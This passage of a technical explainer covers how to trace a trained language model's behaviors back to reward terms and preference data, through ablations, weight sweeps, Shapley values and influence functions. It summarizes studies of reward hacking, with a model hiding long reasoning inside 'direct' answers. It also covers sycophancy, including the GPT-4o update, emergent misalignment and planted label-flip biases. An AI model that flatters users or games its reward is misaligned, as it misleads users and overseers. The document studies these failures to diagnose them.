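Even this correction is exact only at the start of training, because the two models soon produce different rollouts, whose style scores have a different spread. Multiplying the learning rate by a single number is less accurate, because the size of the distortion varies between prompts. Common optimizers such as AdamW also scale each update based on the size of recent gradients, so matching the advantages does not guarantee equally large changes to the model.

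The problem is smaller if the original run used a different normalization. Olmo 3's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so in the example the gap is 1 with or without style. GDPO normalizes each term separately and then adds the results, which gives 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and a gap of 2 with or without style. But GDPO then normalizes again across the whole batch. If every group looked like the one in the example, this would bring the original run's gap back to 1.79, and the 12% difference would return. The difference would at least be the same for every prompt in the batch, which makes it easier to measure and correct.

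Switching to one of these methods just for the ablation would create a new problem, because normalization affects what a model learns. *GDPO* reports that, across five tool-calling runs per method, models trained using GRPO without the standard deviation matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to learn the required format. *Two is better than one* (2026) compared separate and combined normalization using the same prompts, optimizer and seeds. Accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalization, but peaked early and gradually declined with combined normalization. A researcher who switched methods would have to retrain both with and without the reward term, and the result would apply to the new recipe instead of the one that produced the behavior.

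### Branching late: DR Tulu's citation reward

DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes reports with citations. Its main reward came from a language model that graded each report against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Smaller terms rewarded correct formatting, searching and good citations. To test the citation term, Shao and colleagues continued training from the step 650 checkpoint to step 1,300 twice, once with the term and once without.

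| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| ScholarQA | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepResearchBench | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that the model's gains in this phase came mostly from the rubric reward, not from the citation reward. The scores support a narrower claim, that removing the citation reward at step 650 did no visible harm over the next 650 steps. Citation quality probably held up too, since it makes up half of the ScholarQA score.

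But both models had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps. If the reward had taught the agent to cite its sources in that time, both models would have kept the skill and the comparison would look the same. Similarly, suppose a reward term raises the rate of an unwanted habit from 2% to 30% by step 650, and the rate then stays there whether or not the term remains. A full retraining run without the term could show an effect of 28 percentage points, while a branch at step 650 would show none.

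A reward term can have little effect late in training because the model has already learned to satisfy it. DR Tulu's format reward reached its maximum early. After that, nearly every rollout earned the same format score, so the term contributed little to the advantages. Removing it at that point would change almost nothing, even if it had originally taught the model the format.

A late branch can also miss effects that take longer to appear. In DR Tulu's main run, the team switched off the citation reward at step 650 because it had stopped improving performance and was slowing training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. By then the model had trained for 2,700 steps without the reward, about four times as long as in the ablation. No parallel run kept the reward on throughout, so the drop may have had another cause, but it is a good reason not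 to extrapolate from the shorter ablation.

Late branching works well for the narrower question of what happens if the developer removes the term now. It avoids repeating the early steps, and because the runs share a history, random differences in early training can't explain why their results differ. To find out what taught the model a behavior, however, a researcher has to test the saved checkpoints to see when the behavior first appeared, then branch before that point. If the behavior was already in the SFT data, as goblins were for GPT-5.5, even branching at the first step of RL may be too late.

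The DR Tulu experiment also shows that identical settings don't guarantee identical rewards. During training, another model writes new rubric criteria based on the agent's latest responses. Once the two branches write differently, they can receive different criteria. The measured effect of removing the citation reward therefore includes any resulting changes in the rubric reward.

### Removing four terms in turn: RESTL

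Fang, Jin and colleagues (2025) removed each term in their reward, one at a time, in *RESTL*. They trained a Llama model to translate English into signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "the brake must engage within two seconds." Four reward models scored whether a formula included the right conditions, matched the meaning of the English, was about as long as the reference formula and resembled it overall. The table gives formula accuracy on two datasets.

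| Term removed | Weight | STL-DivEn | DeepSTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 68.38% | 59.85% |
| Length | 0.35 | 66.42% | 58.32% |
| Conditions | 0.20 | 65.73% | 55.71% |
| Meaning | 0.25 | 64.24% | 56.83% |
| Overall resemblance | 0.20 | 63.14% | 54.09% |
| All (model before RL) | | 49.56% | 28.50% |

A reward term's weight is a poor guide to its effect. The length term had the largest weight, but removing it reduced accuracy the least. Removing the overall resemblance term, which had a weight of only 0.20, reduced accuracy the most.

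The four drops on STL-DivEn add up to 14.0 points, less than the 18.8 points gained from RL. Fang and colleagues also trained models on each term alone, and each model achieved more than half of the full gain. The terms evidently overlap, and when one is missing the others make up for part of its effect.

RESTL used PPO, which doesn't compare rollouts within a group, so the GRPO calculation above does not apply. Removing a term can still change the balance between the reward and a separate penalty that discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point. The four reward weights add up to 1, and removing the length term lowers the maximum total reward to 0.65. If the other weights and the penalty stayed the same, the penalty became relatively stronger, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

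The ablation also doesn't measure readability, which the length term was meant to improve. Fang and colleagues credit this term with making formulas more readable, and human judges preferred RESTL's formulas to those of other systems. A separate error count found 14 cases of redundancy in RESTL's output, compared with 22 for the model before RL. But neither evaluation included the model trained without the length term, so the experiment can't separate that term's effect on readability from the effects of the other three reward terms.

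### Ablations that measured behavior

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of R1's language-consistency reward that measured language consistency with and without it. The test used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, rather than R1 itself. This model also mixed languages during RL. Its language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and remained stable with it. With the reward, math performance was about the same and coding was slightly worse. Because the decline was gradual, a shorter run would have underestimated the effect.

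*Think Natively* (2025) reports a larger effect from a similar experiment. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason in the language of the question. Without the language-consistency reward, the model was more accurate but answered every question in English.

In *DeepDive* (2025), a penalty for redundant searches reduced a search agent's tool calls by about 14% and improved its accuracy late in training. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) trained a model that could either reason at length or answer directly. The model could hack the reward by putting long reasoning inside a supposedly direct answer. Without the parts of the reward designed to prevent this, the "direct" answers became much longer after a certain point in training, and the model frequently hacked the reward.

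In all four experiments, the removed term was there to prevent a behavior, so the estimate $\hat{\Delta}_k$ for that behavior is negative. This shows that the term worked, but not what caused the behavior. Something else in training pushed DeepSeek's model toward mixing languages, and the ablation doesn't identify it. The accuracy reward is an obvious candidate, but removing it would also remove most of what the training was for. A developer tracing an unwanted habit such as the goblins is looking for a term whose removal makes the habit fade, and none of the terms removed in these experiments had that effect.

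### Verma's unfinished ablations

Verma's search agent is closer to the usual case of tracing a behavior in a model trained on many reward terms. Its reward combined answer correctness with four behavioral terms. One rewarded answers grounded in the retrieved text, and the others penalized the number of tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. After the accuracy drop at step 1,000, Verma added a gate that multiplies the behavioral terms by a number that rises with correctness, from 0 for a completely wrong answer to 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. Removing a behavioral term therefore doesn't change the reward for completely wrong answers.

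| Change | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All four behavioral terms removed | Stopped near step 600 | Training collapsed, with excessive tool calls |
| Gate removed | Finished | Training survived, but performance was worse |
| Clip-Cov, a method for maintaining exploration, switched off | Finished | Training survived but was erratic |
| Gate given a constant weight | Finished | Worst of these first four |
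| Grounding removed | Ran out of memory near step 618 | Grounding appears essential |
| Tool-call penalty removed | Paused near step 250 | No conclusion |
| Repeated-search penalty removed | Not yet started | None |

The first four experiments, which Verma calls structure ablations, tested the overall design. The last three were meant to isolate single terms, but none of them finished. Verma attributes the excessive tool calls to the lack of a penalty for wasted searches. This explanation is plausible, but the run with the excessive calls lacked all four behavioral terms, and the run that could have isolated the tool-call penalty stopped at step 250. Verma therefore labels the explanation as pending.

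Verma, DeepSeek, Shao and colleagues, and Fang and colleagues do not report repeating both arms with different seeds. Fang and colleagues give a spread of ±2.43 points for the full model's accuracy on STL-DivEn but none for the ablated models. Removing the length term lowered accuracy by only 1.96 points, which could easily be chance, as could the 0.6-point difference between Shao and colleagues' two branches. A model switching entirely to English is much harder to explain by chance, even after a single run.

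## Changing reward weights and testing combinations

Removing a reward term compares only its original weight with zero. It doesn't show what happens at weights in between, or whether the term's effect depends on the other terms in the blend. A researcher has to train at several weights to learn the first, and remove terms in combination to learn the second.

### Weight sweeps

In a weight sweep, the researcher trains one model at each of several weights for the same term, always from the same checkpoint, and plots the rate of the target behavior against the weight. An invented sweep of a playfulness term might look like this:

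| Weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with goblin metaphors | 4% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 12% | 12% |

Removing the term from the original blend, where its weight was 0.5, lowers the rate by 8 percentage points. In the sweep, nearly all of this change happens between weights of 0.2 and 0.3. The developer could therefore keep the term at 0.2 and still remove most of the goblins, but lowering it only to 0.4 would have almost no effect.

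Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, ran a six-value sweep on a small model that they had trained from scratch. It answered questions about synthetic stories in which people sell, lend and break objects. Deductive questions ask, for example, who owns an object at the end, and abductive questions ask for an event that the story leaves out. The reward was

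$$R = \begin{cases} \lambda P + (1-\lambda)A & \text{if } A = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } A = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $A$ is 1 if the final answer is right, $P$ is 1 if the written reasoning fully matches the reference solution, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the reasoning process. They trained at $\lambda$ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, on two different mixes of data.

With $\lambda = 0$, which rewards only the outcome, abductive performance fell below that of the pretrained model on both mixes. A process weight of 0.2 restored it. Deductive gains peaked at a weight of 0.8. Gains on two other question types, both about family relationships, stayed positive but fluctuated at weights above 0.2.

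The way GRPO computes advantages may partly explain why such a small weight was enough. In groups where every rollout has the right answer, the process term has the same effect at a weight of 0.2 as at 1, as with the playfulness term in the earlier GRPO example.

Groups that include wrong answers respond more gradually. Suppose one rollout has the right answer and sound reasoning, a second has the right answer and faulty reasoning, and two more have wrong answers. The second rollout's advantage changes as follows:

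| $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | +1.00 | +0.77 | +0.47 | +0.12 | −0.24 | −0.58 |

Training reinforces the lucky answer when $\lambda$ is below $2/3$ and discourages it when $\lambda$ is above $2/3$. This threshold is the value of $\lambda$ at which the rollout's reward equals the group average, so it moves as the model gets more answers right. A threshold found at one stage of training may not hold at another.

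Two features of the experiment limit what it shows. The test counted a response as correct only if its reasoning also matched the reference, so at $\lambda = 0$ the model got no reward for part of what the test measured. Zhu and colleagues also ran each setting only once, and they warn that gaps of a few points don't reliably rank the settings.

Raising a term's weight doesn't always produce more of what the term rewards. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained models to turn written descriptions into business flowcharts, with separate scores for correct syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. Raising the syntax weight from 1/3 to 3/5 lowered a fine-tuned Llama model's syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662 but barely changed a Qwen model's score (0.888 against 0.881).

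The weights always added up to 1, so this change also cut each of the other two weights from 1/3 to 1/5. Chance may also have played a part. Rombach and colleagues tested two separately coded but mathematically identical versions of the equal-weight reward. When training started from a Llama model without task-specific fine-tuning, one version led to a syntax score of 0.839 and the other to 0.664. Since identical rewards can lead to scores 0.175 apart, a drop of 0.264 is weaker evidence than it looks. The significance tests don't rule out chance differences between training runs, because they only account for variation between test questions.

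The choice of which runs to report also affects what a sweep shows. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) describes one algorithm that converged at noticeably different speeds in runs with identical settings, and reports results from the fastest of three runs for each method. That may be a fair way to compare methods, but a sweep that reported only the fastest runs would show the best case at each weight instead of the typical one.

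### Redundant terms and synergistic terms

Removing one reward term at a time can mislead even when every measurement is exact. In the invented rates below, two reward terms affect a habit of flattery in two different ways.

| Terms used in training | Redundant pair | Synergistic pair |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | 5% |
| First only | 40% | 6% |
| Second only | 40% | 6% |
| Both | 42% | 40% |

Two rewards might be redundant, such as two judge models that both favor compliments. Removing either judge alone would lower the rate of compliments by only 2 points, because the other still rewards them. Removing both would lower it by 37 points, so an investigator who tests them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither is responsible.

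In the synergistic pair, one term might reward longer answers, which gives the model room for a closing paragraph, and the other might reward the compliments it puts there. Removing either term lowers the rate by 34 points. These two drops add up to 68 points, but the terms together raised the rate by only 35. Removing either term eliminates the whole joint effect, so the sum counts that effect twice, and the drops can't be read as shares of the total.

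The interaction between the terms distinguishes the two cases. If $v$ is the behavior's rate under a given set of terms, the interaction is

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

It is −33 points for the redundant pair and +33 for the synergistic pair. It would be zero if the effects simply added up.

The RESTL experiments in the previous section show some redundancy among the four reward terms, since the accuracy losses from removing each term alone add up to less than the accuracy gained from using all four.

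### Shapley values for reward terms

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a total effect among the contributors to it. *ReShap* (2026) gives the standard definition, which in the notation of this example is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(K - |C| - 1)!}{K!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

- $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of term $i$.
- $N$ is the set of all the reward terms, and $K$ is how many there are.
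- $C$ is a set of terms that doesn't include $i$, and $|C|$ is its size.
- $v(C)$ is the behavior's rate in a model trained on the terms in $C$.

The formula imagines adding the terms one by one in every possible order and averages how much the rate changes when term $i$ joins. With two terms, it is the average of the term's effect on its own and its effect when added to the other:

$$\phi_{\text{redundant}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(35 + 2) = 18.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{synergistic}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 34) = 17.5.$$

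Shapley values always add up to the total effect, here 37 and 35 points. Using them also avoids the mistake of concluding that neither judge in the redundant pair contributed.

However, the average doesn't show what a developer most needs to know, which is the effect of removing one term. The Shapley values in the two cases are almost the same, at 18.5 and 17.5, but removing one term leaves the habit at 40% in the redundant case and cuts it to 6% in the synergistic one. Neither value predicts the result of any single run. An investigator who has completed all four runs should therefore report the four rates, or at least the interaction, alongside the Shapley values.

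Shapley values also take a lot of computation for reward terms. *ReShap* uses them to explain a finished model's decisions, with the model's inputs as the contributors, but for reward terms every set $C$ requires its own training run. Skipping some sets weakens the method. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) criticizes an earlier approach for limiting the subsets it used, because the principle is to evaluate all of them. Fang and colleagues' RESTL runs cover ten of the sixteen possible subsets of four terms, leaving out the six pairs.

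### How many runs each design needs

With $K$ terms, testing single removals takes $K+1$ runs, including the original blend. Also testing the removal of each pair brings the total to $1 + K + K(K-1)/2$. A full factorial design trains on every combination, which takes $2^K$ runs. A fractional factorial design trains on a carefully chosen subset of the combinations.

| Terms | Single removals | Single and pair removals | Full factorial | Fractional, single effects only | Fractional, single and pair effects |
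|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 9 | 37 | 256 | 16 | 64 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 | 32 | 128 |

These counts are for one seed, so using three seeds triples them. The fractional designs assume that interactions among three or more terms are negligible. The designs in the "single effects only" column separate each term's own effect from pairwise interactions, but their results don't always identify which pair is interacting.

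Pair removals detect the redundant judges, because removing both lowers the rate to 5%. They would miss three judges that all favor compliments, since removing any two leaves one in place.

Cutting a design too far can incriminate an innocent term. Suppose terms A and B are the synergistic pair and term C has no effect. An investigator who can afford only four runs trains on A alone, B alone, C alone and all three, and measures rates of 6%, 6%, 5% and 40%. The estimated effect of each term is the average rate with it minus the average rate without it:

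$$\text{A: } \frac{6+40}{2} - \frac{6+5}{2} = 17.5, \qquad \text{C: } \frac{5+40}{2} - \frac{6+6}{2} = 16.5.$$

By symmetry, B's estimate is also 17.5. C's estimate is almost as high because the only run that combines A and B, and so produces the habit, also includes C. Statisticians call this aliasing. One more run, with A and B but not C, would give a rate of 40% and show that C isn't responsible.

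Some combinations, such as those without the correctness term, make little sense as training runs, so an investigator would keep the essential terms in every run and vary only those suspected of causing the behavior. If the design includes a run with no reward, the starting checkpoint isn't always a safe substitute for it, because training with zero reward can still change the model. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* reports that zero reward made responses longer and less accurate, probably because a separate entropy term, which affects how varied the responses are, dominated the updates.

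The effect of a reward term can also depend on the model being trained. Rombach and colleagues trained two models from two starting points with each of six reward functions, for 24 runs in total. Removing a penalty for invalid flowcharts lowered the fine-tuned Qwen model's syntax score from 0.888 to 0.750 but barely changed the fine-tuned Llama model's (0.926 to 0.917). An ablation on a stand-in model that takes less compute to train may therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about the model under investigation.

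### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a possible interaction is the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

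The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable responses. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

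Under GRPO, adding a term can weaken the others even if their weights stay the same, just as removing one can strengthen them. If the new term's weighted scores vary as much as the primary term's and are uncorrelated with them, the primary term's contribution to the advantages shrinks by about 29%. OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm or weights it used, so this only illustrates how dilution could work.

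OpenAI's testing process could easily have missed a synergy. OpenAI says it often tests many small adjustments independently and then combines them into one model. Each of these tests adds one change to the old recipe, whereas a leave-one-term-out run removes one change from the new recipe. In the synergistic example, adding either term alone raises the habit by 1 point, which looks harmless, but adding both raises it by 35 points.

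But the public evidence doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that one change, such as the new feedback reward, caused most of the problem by itself and the individual tests didn't reveal it. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Its other offline evaluations and its tests with a small number of users generally looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

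OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and its post describes no retraining that isolates each change. Restoring the old model fixed the behavior but undid every change at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. A full factorial design would test every combination of the three changes OpenAI names, which would take eight runs, all scored on a sycophancy test.

### Reward bias substitution

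Removing or suppressing one habit can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Bias Substitution* by penalizing long responses. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO and a reward model, and subtracted $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens in a response. They did twelve runs, with four seeds for each of three values of $\lambda$.

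| Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the responses, as intended. It also made the model more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to their levels before this training, so RL on the reward model alone didn't cause the change.

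Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to score confident language highly, so optimization shifts from increasing length to increasing confidence. The results fit this account, but confidence rose only slightly. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and 0.15 of that 0.19 increase came from lower accuracy. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ is 0.29 to 0.52.

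A simplified model in the paper's appendix shows how a change to one feature's reward can move another feature. Suppose length and confidence both have a standard deviation of 1 in the starting model's responses, with correlation $\rho$, and follow a normal distribution. The reward adds one point per unit of length, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training ties the model to its starting point. Removing the reward for length then changes the model's average confidence by

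$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho}{\beta}.$$

If longer responses tend to be less confident, with $\rho = -0.3$, and $\beta = 1$, confidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations, although its own reward hasn't changed. The same formula applies to true quality, so removing a bias can improve the model or damage it, depending on how quality and length are correlated in the starting model's responses. This gives several possible outcomes:

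| True quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues proved that an investigator can't reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection by scoring a fixed set of responses, even if the true quality of every response is known. In their proof, four starting models lead to different outcomes even though the rewards and the fixed test responses are identical. The investigator has to measure the retrained model's own responses, and not only for the behavior the change was meant to affect. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published bias-reduction studies they surveyed reported enough to establish a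 clean success.

This complicates the reading of an ablation in two ways. First, a term can cause a behavior that it doesn't score. Going from $\lambda = 8$ to $\lambda = 0$ is a leave-one-term-out run, and it shows that the length penalty is a cause of the overconfidence. An investigator who looked only for terms that give confident language high scores would have missed the penalty. If the proposed mechanism is right, the overconfidence also depends on the reward model's preference for confidence, which would make it another interaction between two terms. Training with the penalty alone would test this, but the experiment didn't include that run.

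Second, removing a reward term may change other behaviors along with the one being traced. If the goblins disappear after a developer removes a term, the developer should also use the fixed test prompts to check whether another verbal habit has replaced them. The investigator can't assume in advance which habits will change. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to posts about personal conflicts. They found that responses endorsing the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, which suggests that a length penalty might increase sycophancy. In the GRPO experiment, however, the tendency to give in when a user pushed back did not consistently rise or fall as the penalty increased.

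When a removal does lower quality, a weight sweep can help explain why. Lamparth and colleagues suggest removing a fraction of the bias and varying that fraction between 0 and 1. If quality improves at some intermediate value, the full correction was too strong and a smaller one will work. If quality doesn't improve at any value, the supposed bias contained useful information about quality.

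## Tracing a behavior to preference pairs

Retraining with one reward term left out at a time is practical because a reward has only a handful of terms. A preference dataset can have hundreds of thousands of pairs, and testing each pair this way would take a separate run. Researchers instead use a single trained model to compute an attribution score for each pair, then retrain only to test the pairs with the highest scores.

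The three main kinds of score all need example responses that show the target behavior, which they use in place of the behavior's measured rate.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a quantity $f$ would change if one training item counted slightly more. The investigator must be able to calculate $f$ from the model's weights, and one example is the model's average loss on the example responses. The function takes the trained model, the training data and $f$, and returns one number per training item.

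Suppose training has found the weights $\theta^*$ that minimize the average loss. At this minimum, the pulls of all the training items cancel out. Giving item $i$ a little extra weight adds to its pull, and the model's weights shift until the rest of the data pulls back equally hard. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, give the resulting formula:

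$$\mathcal{I}_f(i) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*)$$

- $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of item $i$'s loss, which shows how each weight would have to change to raise that loss fastest.
- $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the measured quantity.
- $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction.
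- $H^{-1}$ is its inverse, which turns a pull on the weights into a movement of the weights.

Removing item $i$ from a dataset of $n$ items changes $f$ by about $-\mathcal{I}_f(i)/n$. If $f$ is the loss on examples of the target behavior, an item with negative influence made those examples more likely, so it helped teach the model the behavior.

The Hessian matters because two pairs that pull equally hard on the weights can have very different influences. In a model with only two weights, for example, the training loss might have a curvature of 10 along the first weight, because many other pairs hold that weight in place, and 0.5 along the second. Pair A pulls on the first weight, pair B pulls equally hard on the second, and $f$ is equally sensitive to both. Dividing by the curvature gives pair A an influence of size 0.1 and pair B one of size 2, which is 20 times as large.

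The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training reached that point. Neither assumption holds for language models, because their loss has many low points and developers usually stop training well before reaching one. The formula also describes a tiny change in the weight of one item, whereas an investigator may want to remove thousands. Adding up individual scores can then mislead, as it can with redundant reward terms, because many similar pairs may each have a small score even if they matter together.

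The Hessian is also enormous. Min and colleagues trained about 42 million weights in their reward model, so the full matrix would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. Practical methods therefore approximate its inverse.

### Gradient similarity

The simplest approximation replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction. Pairs A and B above would then get the same score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, write out this version for a pair $d$ under the DPO loss:

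$$S(d) = \beta^2\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_d)\big)\left\langle \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_j)\big)\big(g_w^{(j)} - g_l^{(j)}\big),\; g_w - g_l \right\rangle$$

Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, $\Delta$ is the margin $\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]$ from the DPO loss, and $j$ runs over $m$ example pairs. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way.

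To trace a behavior, the investigator builds example pairs in which the chosen response shows the behavior and the rejected response doesn't. A training pair scores highly if learning from it would change the weights much as learning from the examples would. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta_d)$ shrinks the score of any pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) adapted LESS to DPO. LESS is a gradient-similarity method that Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024 for selecting instruction-tuning data. The adapted version has five steps.

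1. Train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen model, for four passes over a random 5% of the preference pairs.
2. At several checkpoints, compute each pair's DPO gradient for the adapter's weights, and rescale it as the Adam optimizer would.
3. Compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers using a random projection.
4. Do the same for the example pairs.
5. Score each training pair by how closely its gradient matches those of the examples, averaged over the checkpoints.

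### Activation similarity

The third kind of score needs no gradients. It uses activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads text. Xiao and Aranguri's version takes as input the model before DPO, the preference pairs, and test prompts that the models before and after DPO answer differently. It computes two differences:

$$v_{\text{behavior}} = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0), \qquad v_d = \bar a(x, y_w) - \bar a(x, y_l)$$

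For a test prompt $p$, $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the model's responses before and after DPO. A training pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The function $\bar a$ feeds a prompt and response to the model from before DPO and averages the activations at one layer over the response's tokens. The difference $\bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0)$ gives the direction in which the behavior moved, and $\bar a(x, y_w) - \bar a(x, y_l)$ gives the direction in which the pair pushes the model. The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between these two differences, from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite).

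Because a cosine doesn't depend on vector length, a pair whose responses barely differ can score as high as one whose responses differ greatly. The score also lacks the factor $1-\sigma(\Delta_d)$, so it doesn't reflect whether the model already ranks the pair correctly.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) relates scores of this type to influence functions. The derivation starts from a training example's influence on how strongly the model's activations at a layer point in a chosen direction. It then replaces two matrices with the identity: the inverse Hessian and a matrix that describes how learning from one text carries over to another. This leaves the overlap between the direction and the gradient at that layer, which the paper approximates by a difference in activations. The derivation covers supervised examples, which are compared with the model's own response instead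 of a rejected one.

Discarding the second matrix should matter most when the training text looks unlike the test prompts, and their experiments fit this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were flawed, such as bad medical advice or math solutions with mistakes. Training on such narrow flaws can make a model broadly malicious, an effect called emergent misalignment. Activation scores worked well for medical advice and misaligned opinions, which resemble the test questions for malice. On the math data, the simplest activation score sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and scores that kept an approximate Hessian did better.

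### Planted biases in a reward model

Min and colleagues tested influence functions on biases they had added to preference data. They made two versions of a set of 15,000 pairs from a human preference dataset released by Anthropic. In one, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer response. In the other, they flipped 4.17% to favor the more sycophantic response, as rated by two language models. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each version and scored every training pair by its influence on a clean validation set for that bias. The validation set for length contained 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response. The one for sycophancy contained 171 pairs in which the better response was also the less sycophantic one.

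The AUC measures detection as the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence scores reached 0.800 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while simpler statistical detectors reached at most about 0.6. At the same false-alarm rate, influence scores also caught more flipped pairs than GPT-4o did when shown the responses, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

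These scores help narrow a search but don't identify the individual pairs responsible. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the length flips also flags 33.6% of the other pairs. In a dataset of 15,000 pairs, it would flag about 5,500, of which about 790 (14%) were actually flipped. For sycophancy, only about 6% of the flagged pairs were flipped.

The results also depend heavily on the validation set. When Min and colleagues used pairs in which the longer response was better, the AUC for length bias fell to 0.202, far worse than guessing. With validation pairs from a different dataset, it was 0.620. The size of the set mattered less, and 50 well-chosen pairs were enough for good detection. An investigator tracing a behavior therefore needs examples that isolate it. If the sycophantic examples are also long, the scores may pick out pairs that train the model to write longer responses.

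Min and colleagues then flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and retrained. After they flipped 9.84% of the length dataset, accuracy on the validation pairs with shorter preferred responses rose from 49.9% to 64.1%, higher than the 58.5% achieved with the original, unaltered labels. They suggest that the flips also corrected biases already present in the human data. But they measured this gain on the same validation set they had used to compute the scores, and they didn't compare it with flipping random pairs. Accuracy on pairs with longer preferred responses fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Across both groups, the reward model trained on the original labels was right only about 49% of the time, which is roughly chance.

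### Natural preference data

Planted flips are convenient for testing because their cause is known, but natural biases may be subtler. Min and colleagues therefore also scored the original dataset with no labels flipped. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, compared the responses again without seeing the original labels. For length, they disagreed with the label in 47 of the 100 most suspicious pairs and in 13 of 100 random ones. For sycophancy, the counts were 55 and 33. The scores find questionable labels in real data, but this test doesn't show how those labels affected the reward model.

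Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, retrained a reward model on natural data. They trained a small Llama model on about 8,500 human comparisons of short summaries, removed the pairs that seemed most harmful to its accuracy, and trained it again. Removing the 10% ranked most harmful by influence functions raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on everything, but the gain was not statistically significant. Gradient similarity found harmful pairs about as well as random selection.

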